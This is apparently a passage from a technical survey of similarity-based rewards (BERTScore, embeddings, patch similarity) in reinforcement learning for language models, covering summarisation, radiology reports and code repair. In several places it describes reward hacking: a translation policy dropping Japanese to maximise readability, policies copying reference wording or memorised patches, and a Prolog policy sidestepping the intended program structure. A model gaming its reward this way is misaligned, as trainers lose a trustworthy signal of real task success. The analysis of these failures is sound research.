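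Even a weight of 0.0016 for next-word prediction matters, because the reinforcement term's effective weight can also be small. That term multiplies each token's log-probability by the difference in ROUGE-L between a sampled summary and a baseline summary. If the difference is 0.02, the term's effective weight is about 0.02, only twelve times that of next-word prediction. The differences also change sign from sample to sample and partly cancel, whereas next-word prediction always pushes the model towards the reference. The best $\gamma$ therefore depends on the reward. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that a more suitable metric than ROUGE led to a better model and a lower $\gamma$.

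Recent work mostly relies on the KL penalty to keep the policy fluent. A mixed loss instead pulls the policy towards the references, which helps only if the references are better than the policy's current outputs.

### Adding similarity to a correctness reward

Suppose the reward is correctness plus BERTScore, and a policy gives four wrong answers to a question, with BERTScores of 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90. Correctness is zero for all four, so their rewards differ only in BERTScore. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 0.87 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.022, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update therefore strongly reinforces the wrong answer that most resembles the reference. This may bring the policy closer to a solution if that answer is nearly right, but the answer might only repeat the reference's wording with a different number.

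If the 0.84 answer is correct, its reward rises to 1.84 and its advantage to 1.73. The other answers get advantages of −0.63, −0.58 and −0.53. The policy now learns to favor the correct answer, but similarity hardly affects what it learns.

So BERTScore has almost no influence when some answers are right and others wrong, and complete control when they are all wrong or all right. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a general formula for this. If the rewards in a sum are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

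$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is that of the sum. When a quarter of the answers are correct, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.433. BERTScore's is about 0.022 in this example, so its correlation with the advantage would be only 0.05.

A smaller weight on BERTScore does not solve the problem in the all-wrong group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so their scale does not affect the advantages. Removing that division, as Dr. GRPO does, works better. The advantages in the all-wrong group then range from −0.03 to 0.03, while the only correct answer in a group gets 0.72.

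Bay and Yearick's estimate for maths problems suggests that groups without a mix of right and wrong answers are common. With correctness as the only reward, these groups produce no update. Adding even a small similarity reward makes every one of them produce a full-sized update towards the reference's wording.

### Rescaling similarity before adding it

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, gave similarity a wider range before adding it to other rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams and explain the answers. The reward was an unweighted sum of four parts: the similarity of the explanation to a tutor's, 1 for the correct answer, 1 for the right tags around each part, and a reward for writing some reasoning first. The similarity part was

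$$r_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) - \cos(\mathbf{u}, \bar{\mathbf{v}})\big],$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the embedding of the policy's explanation, $\mathbf{v}$ is that of the tutor's, and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is the average embedding of a random set of texts from the dataset. In practice the result ranged from about 0 to 1, like the correctness reward.

Because the second cosine varies between answers, the subtraction can change their ranking as well as rescale their scores. Suppose a generic explanation has a cosine of 0.80 with the tutor's and 0.70 with the average, while a more specific one has 0.78 and 0.60. The generic explanation scores higher on plain cosine, but the formula gives it 0.40 and the specific one 0.72. This should reduce the credit an explanation gets merely for sounding like an explanation.

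Three language models then acted as judges, comparing explanations from the trained policies, and each policy received an Elo rating based on the judges' verdicts. A policy rated 47 points above another would win about 57% of comparisons between them.

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 |
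| LLM judge | 1481 |
| None (baseline model) | 1467 |

In a separate comparison, accuracy was 58.1% with embedding similarity and 58.0% with either ROUGE-L or the LLM judge. The choice of explanation reward therefore affected how much the judges liked the explanations but not accuracy.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of similarity, because Pappone and colleagues replaced the embedding score with other explanation rewards but did not run the correctness, format and reasoning rewards alone. The results support embeddings over ROUGE-L, at least according to LLM judges, but do not show whether the policy needed an explanation reward at all. The baseline in the last row also had none of the further training. One pass of additional pretraining on textbooks, without reinforcement learning, raised it to 1504, almost level with the ROUGE-L policy.

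### Normalising each reward separately

Trainers can avoid tuning the scales by hand if they normalise each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A = w_c\,\frac{c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + w_s\,\frac{s - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for each reward. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this after seeing another reward outweigh similarity. They trained three small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, which compares a translation with the reference, and the other was a readability score, which varied more between answers. GPT-4o mini judged the results for Llama-3.2-3B as follows.

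| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO on the sum | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its translations was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. That sentence still scored 0.57 on BLEURT, so the similarity reward penalized English output too weakly to keep the policy from abandoning Japanese.

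The win rates need some caution. With Qwen as the starting model, the judge preferred the translations from separate normalisation 88.8% of the time. But BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so neither reward measured whatever improved the translations.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at NVIDIA for a different reason. Suppose the policy writes two answers, there are two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantage twice as large when it passes both. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. It did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code, although none of those tests used a text-similarity metric.

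Trainers sometimes want one objective to have more influence than another. The table uses the earlier group, in which only the answer scoring 0.84 is correct, with weights of 1, and includes the result of a gate for comparison.

| Answer | BERTScore | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, separate normalisation | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.84 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | 0.86 | −0.63 | −1.02 | −0.58 |
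| Wrong | 0.88 | −0.58 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.76 | −0.58 |

Separate normalisation reinforces a wrong answer twice as strongly as the correct one, because it makes a difference of a few hundredths in BERTScore count as much as the difference between right and wrong. The correct answer gets the largest advantage only if the weight on similarity is less than 0.86 times the weight on correctness. Training discourages the wrong answer that scored 0.90 only if the weight on similarity is less than 0.43 times the weight on correctness. When all four answers are wrong, separate normalisation gives the same advantages as the plain sum.

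*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, raises the same objection where safety is one of the rewards. A conversation that breaks a safety rule but reaches its goal unusually well can receive a higher advantage than a safe one.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, used separate normalisation with BERTScore. Their 7-billion-parameter policy watches a film clip, describes the scene, reasons about it and then speaks as one of the characters. It receives four rewards:

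- a format reward, with a weight of 1.0
- the BERTScore $F_1$ of the spoken line against the reference line, with a weight of 1.0
- a score for how well the description matches the video frames, with a weight of 0.8
- the increase in the reference line's probability, under a fixed model, once that model sees the description and reasoning, with a weight of 0.8

An LLM judge scored the policies out of 100 for visual grounding, fit with the character and situation, and natural dialogue.

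| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruct model | 69.17 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 69.79 |
| Reinforcement learning with all four rewards | 73.13 |
| Without the video-matching reward | 72.44 |
| Without the probability reward | 69.90 |

No run leaves out BERTScore, so the ablation does not isolate its contribution. But the policy in the last row, trained on BERTScore, format and video matching, finished only 0.11 points above the fine-tuned model it started from. Nearly all of the gain depended on the probability reward, which also uses the reference line but does not compare the policy's wording with it.

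Wang and colleagues also raised BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and kept the other three at 1.0. All three of the judge's scores fell, and the score for character and situation dropped from 70.54 to 67.29. They conclude that too much weight on similarity encourages superficial matching. But this drop is large for such a small change, and their main results come from single training runs, so chance may account for some of it.

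### Similarity behind a gate

A gate gives credit for similarity only to answers that pass another check. With correctness as the gate and weights of 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of its BERTScore, and a correct one gets 1 plus its BERTScore. When all four answers in the example are wrong, every advantage is 0, so they provide no training signal. When only the 0.84 answer is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others' are −0.58 each.

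A gate does not help when every answer in a group is correct. The advantages then run from −1.34 to 1.34 again, and the policy learns to avoid the correct answer that least resembles the reference. This may be useful if the references contain well-made explanations. If each reference is just one possible wording, the trainer can switch off the similarity reward for these groups.

Liu and colleagues compared gates with weights on maths problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit. The length limit was much easier to satisfy, and the policy tended to optimise for it even when correctness had the larger weight. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better than adjusting the weights. A similarity reward is probably also easier to earn than a correctness reward, since a policy can gain some of it by copying the references'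 tone and layout. A gate is therefore a sensible choice for similarity too, although Liu and colleagues did not test it with a similarity reward.

The drawback of a gate is that it removes partial credit when that credit would help the policy most. Plashchinsky's GPT-2, for example, would have received almost no reward behind a gate on correctness. A gate also requires something to check, which for open-ended requests might be the format or the language. Wang and colleagues gate on format by giving zero for every reward that depends on a section missing from the policy's output.

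### Similarity as pass or fail

A threshold deals with bad groups in another way, by refusing credit to answers that are not similar enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* describes a soft version for Tibetan. The reward is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line to 1:

$$r_{\text{sim}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

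With $\tau = 0.56$, for example, an answer with an embedding similarity of 0.50 gets 0 and one with 0.70 gets 0.32. The researchers set $\tau$ at roughly the level the policy had reached after brief supervised fine-tuning, so that training would not reinforce the best of several poor answers. The full reward is $1.5\, r_{\text{sim}} + r_{\text{lang}}$, where $r_{\text{lang}}$ is 1 if the answer keeps to one language and 0 otherwise. The embedding model handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so a mixture of the two could score well without this check.

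The ablation on translation between Tibetan and Chinese compared four rewards:

| Reward | Embedding similarity after training |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.231 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the language check, which was very large. Without it, the policy ended far below its starting score of 0.559. The contribution of embedding similarity is less clear because no run used the language check alone. Success was also measured by the same embedding similarity that the best run had trained on, which made the comparison with BLEU unfair.

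Other tests in the study did not depend on that measure. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred translations from supervised fine-tuning on all the data in 59% of comparisons, against 34% for the policy trained on similarity. For Tibetan headlines, where many different answers are good, the judge preferred the similarity policy by 51% to 35%. After the translation training, the similarity policy also scored higher on a Chinese reading test, with 47.0 against 41.8, so it had forgotten less. These results compare whole training procedures, so they do not separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning itself.

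Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, apply a hard threshold to a mixture of three scores. They trained a model that reads images to write captions, solve geometry problems and describe chest X-rays. The combined score is

$$S = 0.6\, S_{\text{sim}} + 0.28\, S_{\text{fact}} + 0.12\, S_{\text{ent}},$$

where $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the cosine of two sentence embeddings, $S_{\text{fact}}$ comes from a model that judges whether the answer and the reference entail or contradict each other, and $S_{\text{ent}}$ measures how many named entities they share. An answer gets a reward of +1 if $S$ exceeds the threshold and −1 if it does not. The threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 early in training.

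With these numbers, the threshold works partly as a gate. Suppose an answer uses nearly the same words and all the same entities as the reference but contradicts it, so it gets 0 for factual consistency. It can score at most 0.72. It could pass a threshold of 0.7 with a cosine above 0.967, which is not unusual for a sentence with one word reversed, but it fails once the threshold has risen past 0.72. A faithful paraphrase with a cosine of only 0.80 and full marks on the other two scores gets 0.88 and passes.

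A hard threshold can keep a weak policy from learning, because if all the sampled answers fail, they all get −1 and there is no update. This may be why training with the reward alone barely helped on chest X-rays, where BLEU-1, the share of matching single words, rose only from 0.116 to 0.118. Yan and colleagues therefore gave the policy the beginning of the reference answer and had it write the rest, shortening the given part to nothing over the first sixteenth of training. They also gave more weight to difficult examples. With these changes, BLEU-1 reached 0.334, close to the 0.340 of supervised fine-tuning.

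Their main ablation tests the prefix and the weighting of examples, so it provides little evidence about similarity. They also varied the 0.6 weight from 0 to 1, a range that includes a reward without embedding similarity, and 0.6 gave the best results. But they judged those runs by metrics such as BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, which also measure closeness to the reference, so the results cannot show whether embedding similarity made the answers more accurate.

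### Comparing facts in radiology reports

Radiology shows why a trainer might add a factual check. "No pleural effusion" and "small pleural effusion" share two of their three words, but only the second reports fluid around the lungs. Much early reinforcement learning in this field rewarded word overlap with a radiologist's report. The review *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes two alternative rewards from Miura and colleagues. One extracts medical entities from both reports and counts the matches. The other also checks for contradictions between the sentences containing those entities, such as those caused by negation.

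*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) turns the generated and reference reports into graphs and uses an $F$-score for how well the graphs agree as the reward. A program called RadGraph finds the entities in each report, labels each one as, for example, a body part or an observation, and links them with relations such as "located at". Three versions of the reward compare the entities alone, the entities and whether each has a relation, or the entities together with their relations. If RadGraph labels an effusion as present in one report and absent in the other, the two entities do not match, even though the word is the same.

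Researchers have also combined such checks with BERTScore. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the RadCliQ metric, which puts RadGraph's $F_1$, BERTScore, BLEU and a comparison of clinical findings on a common scale and takes their weighted sum, with the aim of agreeing better with radiologists. The paper uses RadCliQ to evaluate finished models, so this is evidence for BERTScore as part of an evaluation metric, but it does not show what BERTScore would add as a reward.

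The more recent *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses four rewards and no general similarity score. The rewards cover the parts of the body that the model inspects, the findings in its intermediate reasoning, the findings in the final report, and the report's RadGraph score. The rewards for findings give extra weight to rare observations, which would barely affect a word-overlap metric. The RadGraph score averages three levels of strictness, so a report gets some credit for naming the right finding even if it gives the wrong location. The report is still compared with a reference, but the comparison uses extracted facts, so a paraphrase gets full credit if the extraction program recognises it.

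## Code repair: similarity to a known fix compared with running the tests

Code, unlike chat answers and radiology reports, can be checked by running it. Open-source projects often publish both a developer's bug fix and the tests that confirm it. Researchers can therefore score a model's patch (a set of edits to the code) both by its similarity to the developer's patch and by whether it passes the tests. They can then find errors in the similarity reward by looking at cases where the two scores conflict.

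### Three patches for one bug

Suppose a function averages a list of numbers called `xs` with the line `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`. An empty list makes it divide by zero and crash, when it should return 0. The developer fixes this by inserting one line above:

`if len(xs) == 0: return 0`

The policy samples three patches. The table compares each new line with the developer's, character by character, using the `SequenceMatcher` ratio described earlier. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages, first with that ratio as the reward and then with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing.

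| New line | Works? | Ratio | Advantage from the ratio | Advantage from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if len(xs) != 0: return 0` | no | 0.96 | 1.08 | −1.41 |
| `if not xs: return 0` | yes | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| `return sum(xs) / max(1, len(xs))`, replacing the old line | yes | 0.28 | −1.33 | 0.71 |

The patch with `!=` differs from the developer's by one character, which reverses the condition. The function now returns 0 for every non-empty list and still crashes on an empty one, so it is worse than the unpatched function. The patch with `max` is correct, since it divides 0 by 1 when the list is empty, but `SequenceMatcher` matches only `len(xs)`. Training on similarity would strongly reinforce the `!=` patch and discourage the `max` patch.

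### SWE-RL

A policy might make such mistakes rarely enough for the reward to work anyway. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, tested this on a large scale at Meta. From GitHub's public record they gathered about 11 million pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project, and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. Each prompt contained the bug report, known as an issue, and the full text of the files that the developer had changed. It also contained some related files that needed no change, because in earlier experiments without them the model had learned to edit every file it saw. The reward was

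$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong,} \\ \text{ratio}(\text{policy's patch},\ \text{developer's patch}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and training took 1,600 steps. Each step used 32 issues and 16 sampled patches per issue, so the reward program scored about 819,000 patches without running any of them.

The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, with tests that decide whether a patch works. Training needed no tests, but this score depended on tests as well as on the reward. The model wrote 500 patches for each issue, and a program chose one with the help of up to 30 tests that the model had also written. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%.

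Wei and colleagues tested the repair step alone by giving each model the files that needed changing. Each model wrote a single patch, except in one run that took a majority vote among 20 patches.

| Model | Patches in a valid format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama before training, majority vote | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
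| SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Most of the gain over the starting model probably comes from learning to format patches correctly. Before training, Llama solved 44% of the issues for which it produced a valid patch (5.4% out of 12.2% of all issues), compared with 36% afterwards. Its repairs did not necessarily get worse, since the issues for which it could produce a valid patch before training may have been easier. Still, the rise in issues solved from 5.4% to 34.8% is weak evidence for similarity as a reward. Llama's inexperience with the format also helps explain why this instruct model gained so much when similarity rewards harmed instruct models in chat.

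The lead over supervised fine-tuning, 26 issues out of 500, is more informative because both trained models had learned the format. However, their training data differed. The fine-tuned model was trained on reasoning and patches that Llama itself had generated from the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and chat data.

The best evidence that partial credit helped comes from an ablation in which Wei and colleagues trained another copy of Llama with a reward of 1 for reproducing the developer's patch exactly and 0 for any other valid patch. Real patches vary so much that exact matches were rare, which left little to reinforce, and the average reward was still near zero at the end of training. This copy learned the format about as well as the main model but was worse at repair, so the graded score must have helped with more than format.

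The main model also improved on tasks outside its training. Its accuracy at predicting the output of short programs rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, and its mathematics score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. But supervised fine-tuning did almost as well on program outputs, at 75.1%. In mathematics, the starting model scores 70.9% under a grader that also accepts another common answer format, which removes most of the gain.

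Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward compares text rather than function, and may discourage the policy from exploring equivalent fixes.

### SWE-bench Verified since 2025

In February 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters was 41.0%. A year later, the best score for any model was 80.9%, and OpenAI, which had released the benchmark in August 2024, stopped reporting results on it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls OpenAI's reversal the most visible instance of a wider problem with coding benchmarks.

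OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the claim in its title. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could also reproduce the developer's patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so all had seen part of the benchmark in training.

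A policy can also earn the full similarity reward by remembering the developer's patch, without working out what caused the bug. Wei and colleagues left the benchmark's projects out of their reinforcement learning data, but Llama may have seen them in pretraining. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents on known security flaws and found that about 25% of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the developers'.

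Developers now report results on newer benchmarks, including FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1. Both are listed in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announces a coding model trained by reinforcement learning. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduces 100 tasks written by practising engineers, on which the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 67.3%. The grading relies mostly on running code. For nearly half of the tasks, Pigott also checked that the grader correctly classifies alternative, lazy and adversarial patches. A similarity metric would probably fail that check for the same reason it misjudges the patches to the averaging function.

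### Lexical and semantic similarity in Nemotron-Cascade

SWE-RL's starting model seldom wrote a valid patch, so its results don't show how much a similarity reward helps a model that usually does. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a paper from NVIDIA by Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), provides evidence on this. They trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, which they had already fine-tuned on code repair, with different rewards. One reward was lexical similarity, which compared the text of the model's patch with the text of the known fix, much as in SWE-RL. Another was semantic similarity, for which they asked a second language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether the two patches were similar in meaning and used the probability of "YES" as the reward.

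Both rewards gave 1 for a patch identical to the known fix, −1 for one that the program could not parse, and 0 for leaving the code unchanged. The rule for unchanged code keeps a model from earning a high similarity reward by copying the buggy code, which usually looks a lot like its corrected version.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version of each reward that set any score below 0.5 to 0. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over four runs. In one setting the model received the files that needed changing, and in the other it received four files that a search had selected.

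| Reward | Correct files given | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Lexical | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Lexical, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Semantic | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Semantic, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

All four rewards helped, but by far less than in SWE-RL, which fits the view that much of Llama's gain there came from learning the format. The improvement was larger when the files were found by search. Many training prompts included irrelevant files, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to ignore them.

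Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable, because removing them helped, but that semantic scores are useful even when low. This is plausible, since two patches that score 0.25 and 0.30 both look little like the developer's, and the gap between them may reflect only a few shared variable names. But the evidence is thin, because removing the low lexical scores gained only 0.2 points in one setting and 0.4 in the other, which is one or two issues out of 500. Semantic similarity also beats plain lexical similarity by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, and it requires running a 72-billion-parameter model on every sampled patch.

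The threshold also doesn't lower high scores for wrong patches. In the averaging example, it would cut the correct patch's score from 0.28 to 0 and leave the broken patch's 0.96 unchanged.

### Comparing the structure of code

A cheaper way to look past the wording is to compare how two programs are built. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, did this for security flaws in C and C++ code, where datasets seldom include tests or a working build. Their reward is the average of four scores:

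- BLEU
- the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the policy's patch (a syntax tree divides code into nested parts, such as a condition inside an `if` statement)
- the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the policy's patch (a link records that one value depends on another)
- the similarity of the two control-flow graphs, which map the possible orders in which statements can run

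A patch that does not parse gets 0.

These scores should be fairer than BLEU to a patch that renames a variable or writes a step differently. But two programs can have the same structure and do different things. Changing `==` to `!=` in the averaging function doesn't change the data flow or the possible paths, so those two comparisons would probably miss the error. The syntax comparison would catch it only if the tree records which operator the code uses. The syntax and data-flow scores also measure only how much of the reference the patch covers, so extra code doesn't lower either score.

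Adding the three structural scores to a BLEU-only reward raised the policy's CodeBLEU by a relative 7.67%. CodeBLEU combines n-gram, syntax-tree and data-flow similarity, so the gain mostly confirms that training raised what the reward measured. Four security experts rated 309 patches from the finished system and considered 58% of them good enough to work from, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. The experts, too, judged how close each patch was in meaning to the developer's patch, and neither evaluation ran the patched code.

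Structural similarity can also supplement tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes PPO-Coder, which adds syntax-tree and data-flow similarity to test results. The similarity gives the policy some guidance when few of its programs pass the tests.

### Adding similarity to a correct-answer check

Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, examined whether similarity helps when the reward already includes the result of running the program. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve school maths problems in Prolog, a programming language of facts and logical rules. One reward was based on whether the numerical answer, syntax and format were correct. Another also included the embedding similarity between the model's program and a reference program, and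 the overlap in the names of their predicates, which are the relations a Prolog program defines.

The table gives accuracy in percent for four different prompts. With several tries, the model could write up to 20 programs and stopped at the first one that produced a number.

| Prompt | One try, no similarity | One try, similarity | Several tries, no similarity | Several tries, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
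| Minimal | 77.9 | 80.3 | 85.3 | 84.5 |
| Fixed layout | 85.3 | 73.6 | 89.9 | 84.5 |
| Every number as a named fact | 34.4 | 33.1 | 66.9 | 73.6 |
| Self-review | 74.4 | 79.7 | 88.5 | 88.3 |

The highest accuracy, 89.9%, came from a reward without similarity. But adding similarity gave better results in three of the eight comparisons, which contradicts Mellgren and colleagues' claim that the simpler reward was consistently the most accurate. Averaged over the prompts, accuracy on one try was 68.0% without similarity and 66.7% with it. On several tries, it was 82.7% in both cases. Each figure comes from only 375 problems, so the effect of similarity depends on the prompt, chance, or both.

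Rewarding correct answers also left a loophole. Mellgren and colleagues wanted programs whose logic a person could inspect, but the most accurate policy reasoned in ordinary language and then wrote a minimal program for the last calculation. Only 1.6% of its programs both defined a predicate beyond the required one and contained an arithmetic constraint. With the same prompt, the similarity reward raised the programs' similarity to the references from 8% to 32%, but the share with this structure reached only 3.2%.

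A more elaborate reward checked for the structure directly and penalised hard-coded answers, among other changes. It raised the share to 89.6%, with 83.7% accuracy. When trainers can write a check for the property they want, using that check seems to work better than rewarding similarity to examples that have the property.

### What tests cost and what they miss

Similarity is attractive for code repair mainly because it doesn't require a working copy of the software. To run a project's tests, trainers have to install the right version of the project and of everything it depends on, usually in an isolated container. According to Wang, Lee and colleagues, the difficulty of managing so many containers had limited earlier test-based training to about 10,000 distinct problems. SWE-RL, which used similarity instead, could draw on millions of pull requests.

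Running code also takes time. NVIDIA's team used tests for competition programming, where each problem is self-contained. Checking one batch of about 1,000 programs took 1,172 seconds at first, and 416 seconds after the team stopped making each check wait for the others.

Bad patches can pass tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix, and 7.8% of the patches failed when the researchers ran all of the project's tests. In newly generated tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developer's patch. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. One patch was meant to stop a false error about imaginary coordinates. It switched off the check in the affected mode,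 so the program then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

The problem is worse when there is only one test. Shen, Li and colleagues gave coding agents an input that crashed a program and asked them to repair the underlying security flaw. The three best agents stopped that crash in more than 97% of tasks, but solved only 57% to 59% when the researchers also tried related crashing inputs and checked that the program still handled normal inputs correctly.

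Tests can also reject good patches. In 35.5% of the problems that OpenAI reviewed, the tests required details of the developer's implementation, so they partly measured similarity to the known fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct patch without that function failed.

Trainers can improve a test suite by adding cases, as Shen, Li and colleagues did by generating inputs automatically. Adding reference patches would help a similarity reward less, because a broken patch that nearly copies a reference would still score well.

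### What recent systems use

Recent coding models generally train on test results where tests are available. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, name Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as examples. Because a pass or fail result cannot distinguish between two failed attempts, they combined the tests with a reward model. The reward model reads the full record of an agent's work, without a reference patch, and estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded. Training with both signals solved 3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than training with tests alone. The reward model still depends on tests indirectly, since its training labels came from test results.

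The same work illustrates that a score can be good at choosing among finished patches and still be a poor reward. Two early versions of the reward model were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards, one led to steady improvement, but training with the other collapsed. The version that led to collapse often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones. These errors matter more in training than in selection because every attempt affects the update.

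None of these studies trained the same model on the same issues once with a similarity reward and once with a test-based reward. The closest comparison is between finished systems. The final 14-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained with semantic similarity, solved 43.1% of SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with tests, solved 42.2%. But the Nemotron model had also been trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and the two systems approached the issues differently, so their similar scores are little evidence of how the rewards compare.

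Masud and colleagues advise trainers to use tests as the main reward for code repair whenever the tests can run, and to add similarity only as a supplement. They recommend similarity as a main reward for written descriptions of code, because tests cannot check them. For code completion and security repair, where the code often cannot run, they suggest similarity or other comparisons with a reference.

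## Where similarity rewards the wrong thing

In code repair, tests can show when a similarity reward has favoured a bad patch. Trainers of chatbots, translators and summarisers usually have no such tests and must work out from the policy's behaviour what the reward taught it. Four things can go wrong:

- A wrong answer earns a high reward because it looks like the reference.
- A right answer earns a low reward because it looks different.
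- The policy learns generic, repetitive, padded or copied text that suits the metric.
- The policy imitates the reference well, but the reference is poor.

A better metric can reduce all of these problems except the poor reference, which the policy would then imitate more closely.

### Wrong answers that look like the reference

A false statement often differs from a true one by a single word, as in the drug-advice example, where the dangerous answer scored highest. Controlled tests found that embeddings can miss similar differences. But a policy might produce such answers too rarely for the reward to reinforce them.

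Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, provide some evidence from training. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models to answer legal questions from ten retrieved passages and cite the relevant sections. Every run rewarded the right format and citations. One version of the reward added the answer's embedding similarity to a reference answer. Another added an LLM judge's scores for how fully the answer covered the reference and whether it contradicted it. GPT-4o then graded the models on commercial law, which they had been trained on. In the table, consistency is the share of answers that do not contradict the reference.

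| Starting model | Coverage: start | Coverage: judge | Coverage: similarity | Consistency: start | Consistency: judge | Consistency: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.720 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.823 |
| Typhoon2 | 0.559 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.855 | 0.903 | 0.876 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.556 | 0.668 | 0.721 | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.855 |

Training on similarity led to higher coverage than training with the judge, even though the judge's reward measured coverage directly. But the policies trained on similarity contradicted the reference more often. With Qwen2.5, 17.7% of answers contradicted it after training on similarity, compared with 14.0% after training with the judge and 16.0% before training. This pattern is consistent with a metric that rewards answers for discussing the right points but barely penalizes them for reversing one.

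The similarity reward was still better than no reward for the answer. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 with rewards for only format and citations, coverage was 0.548 and consistency 0.804. Similarity also used less compute than the judge, at 104 GPU-hours per run compared with 264.

Related answers can also have similar embeddings when only one of them is correct. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have very similar embeddings but are different answers to a question about where something happened.

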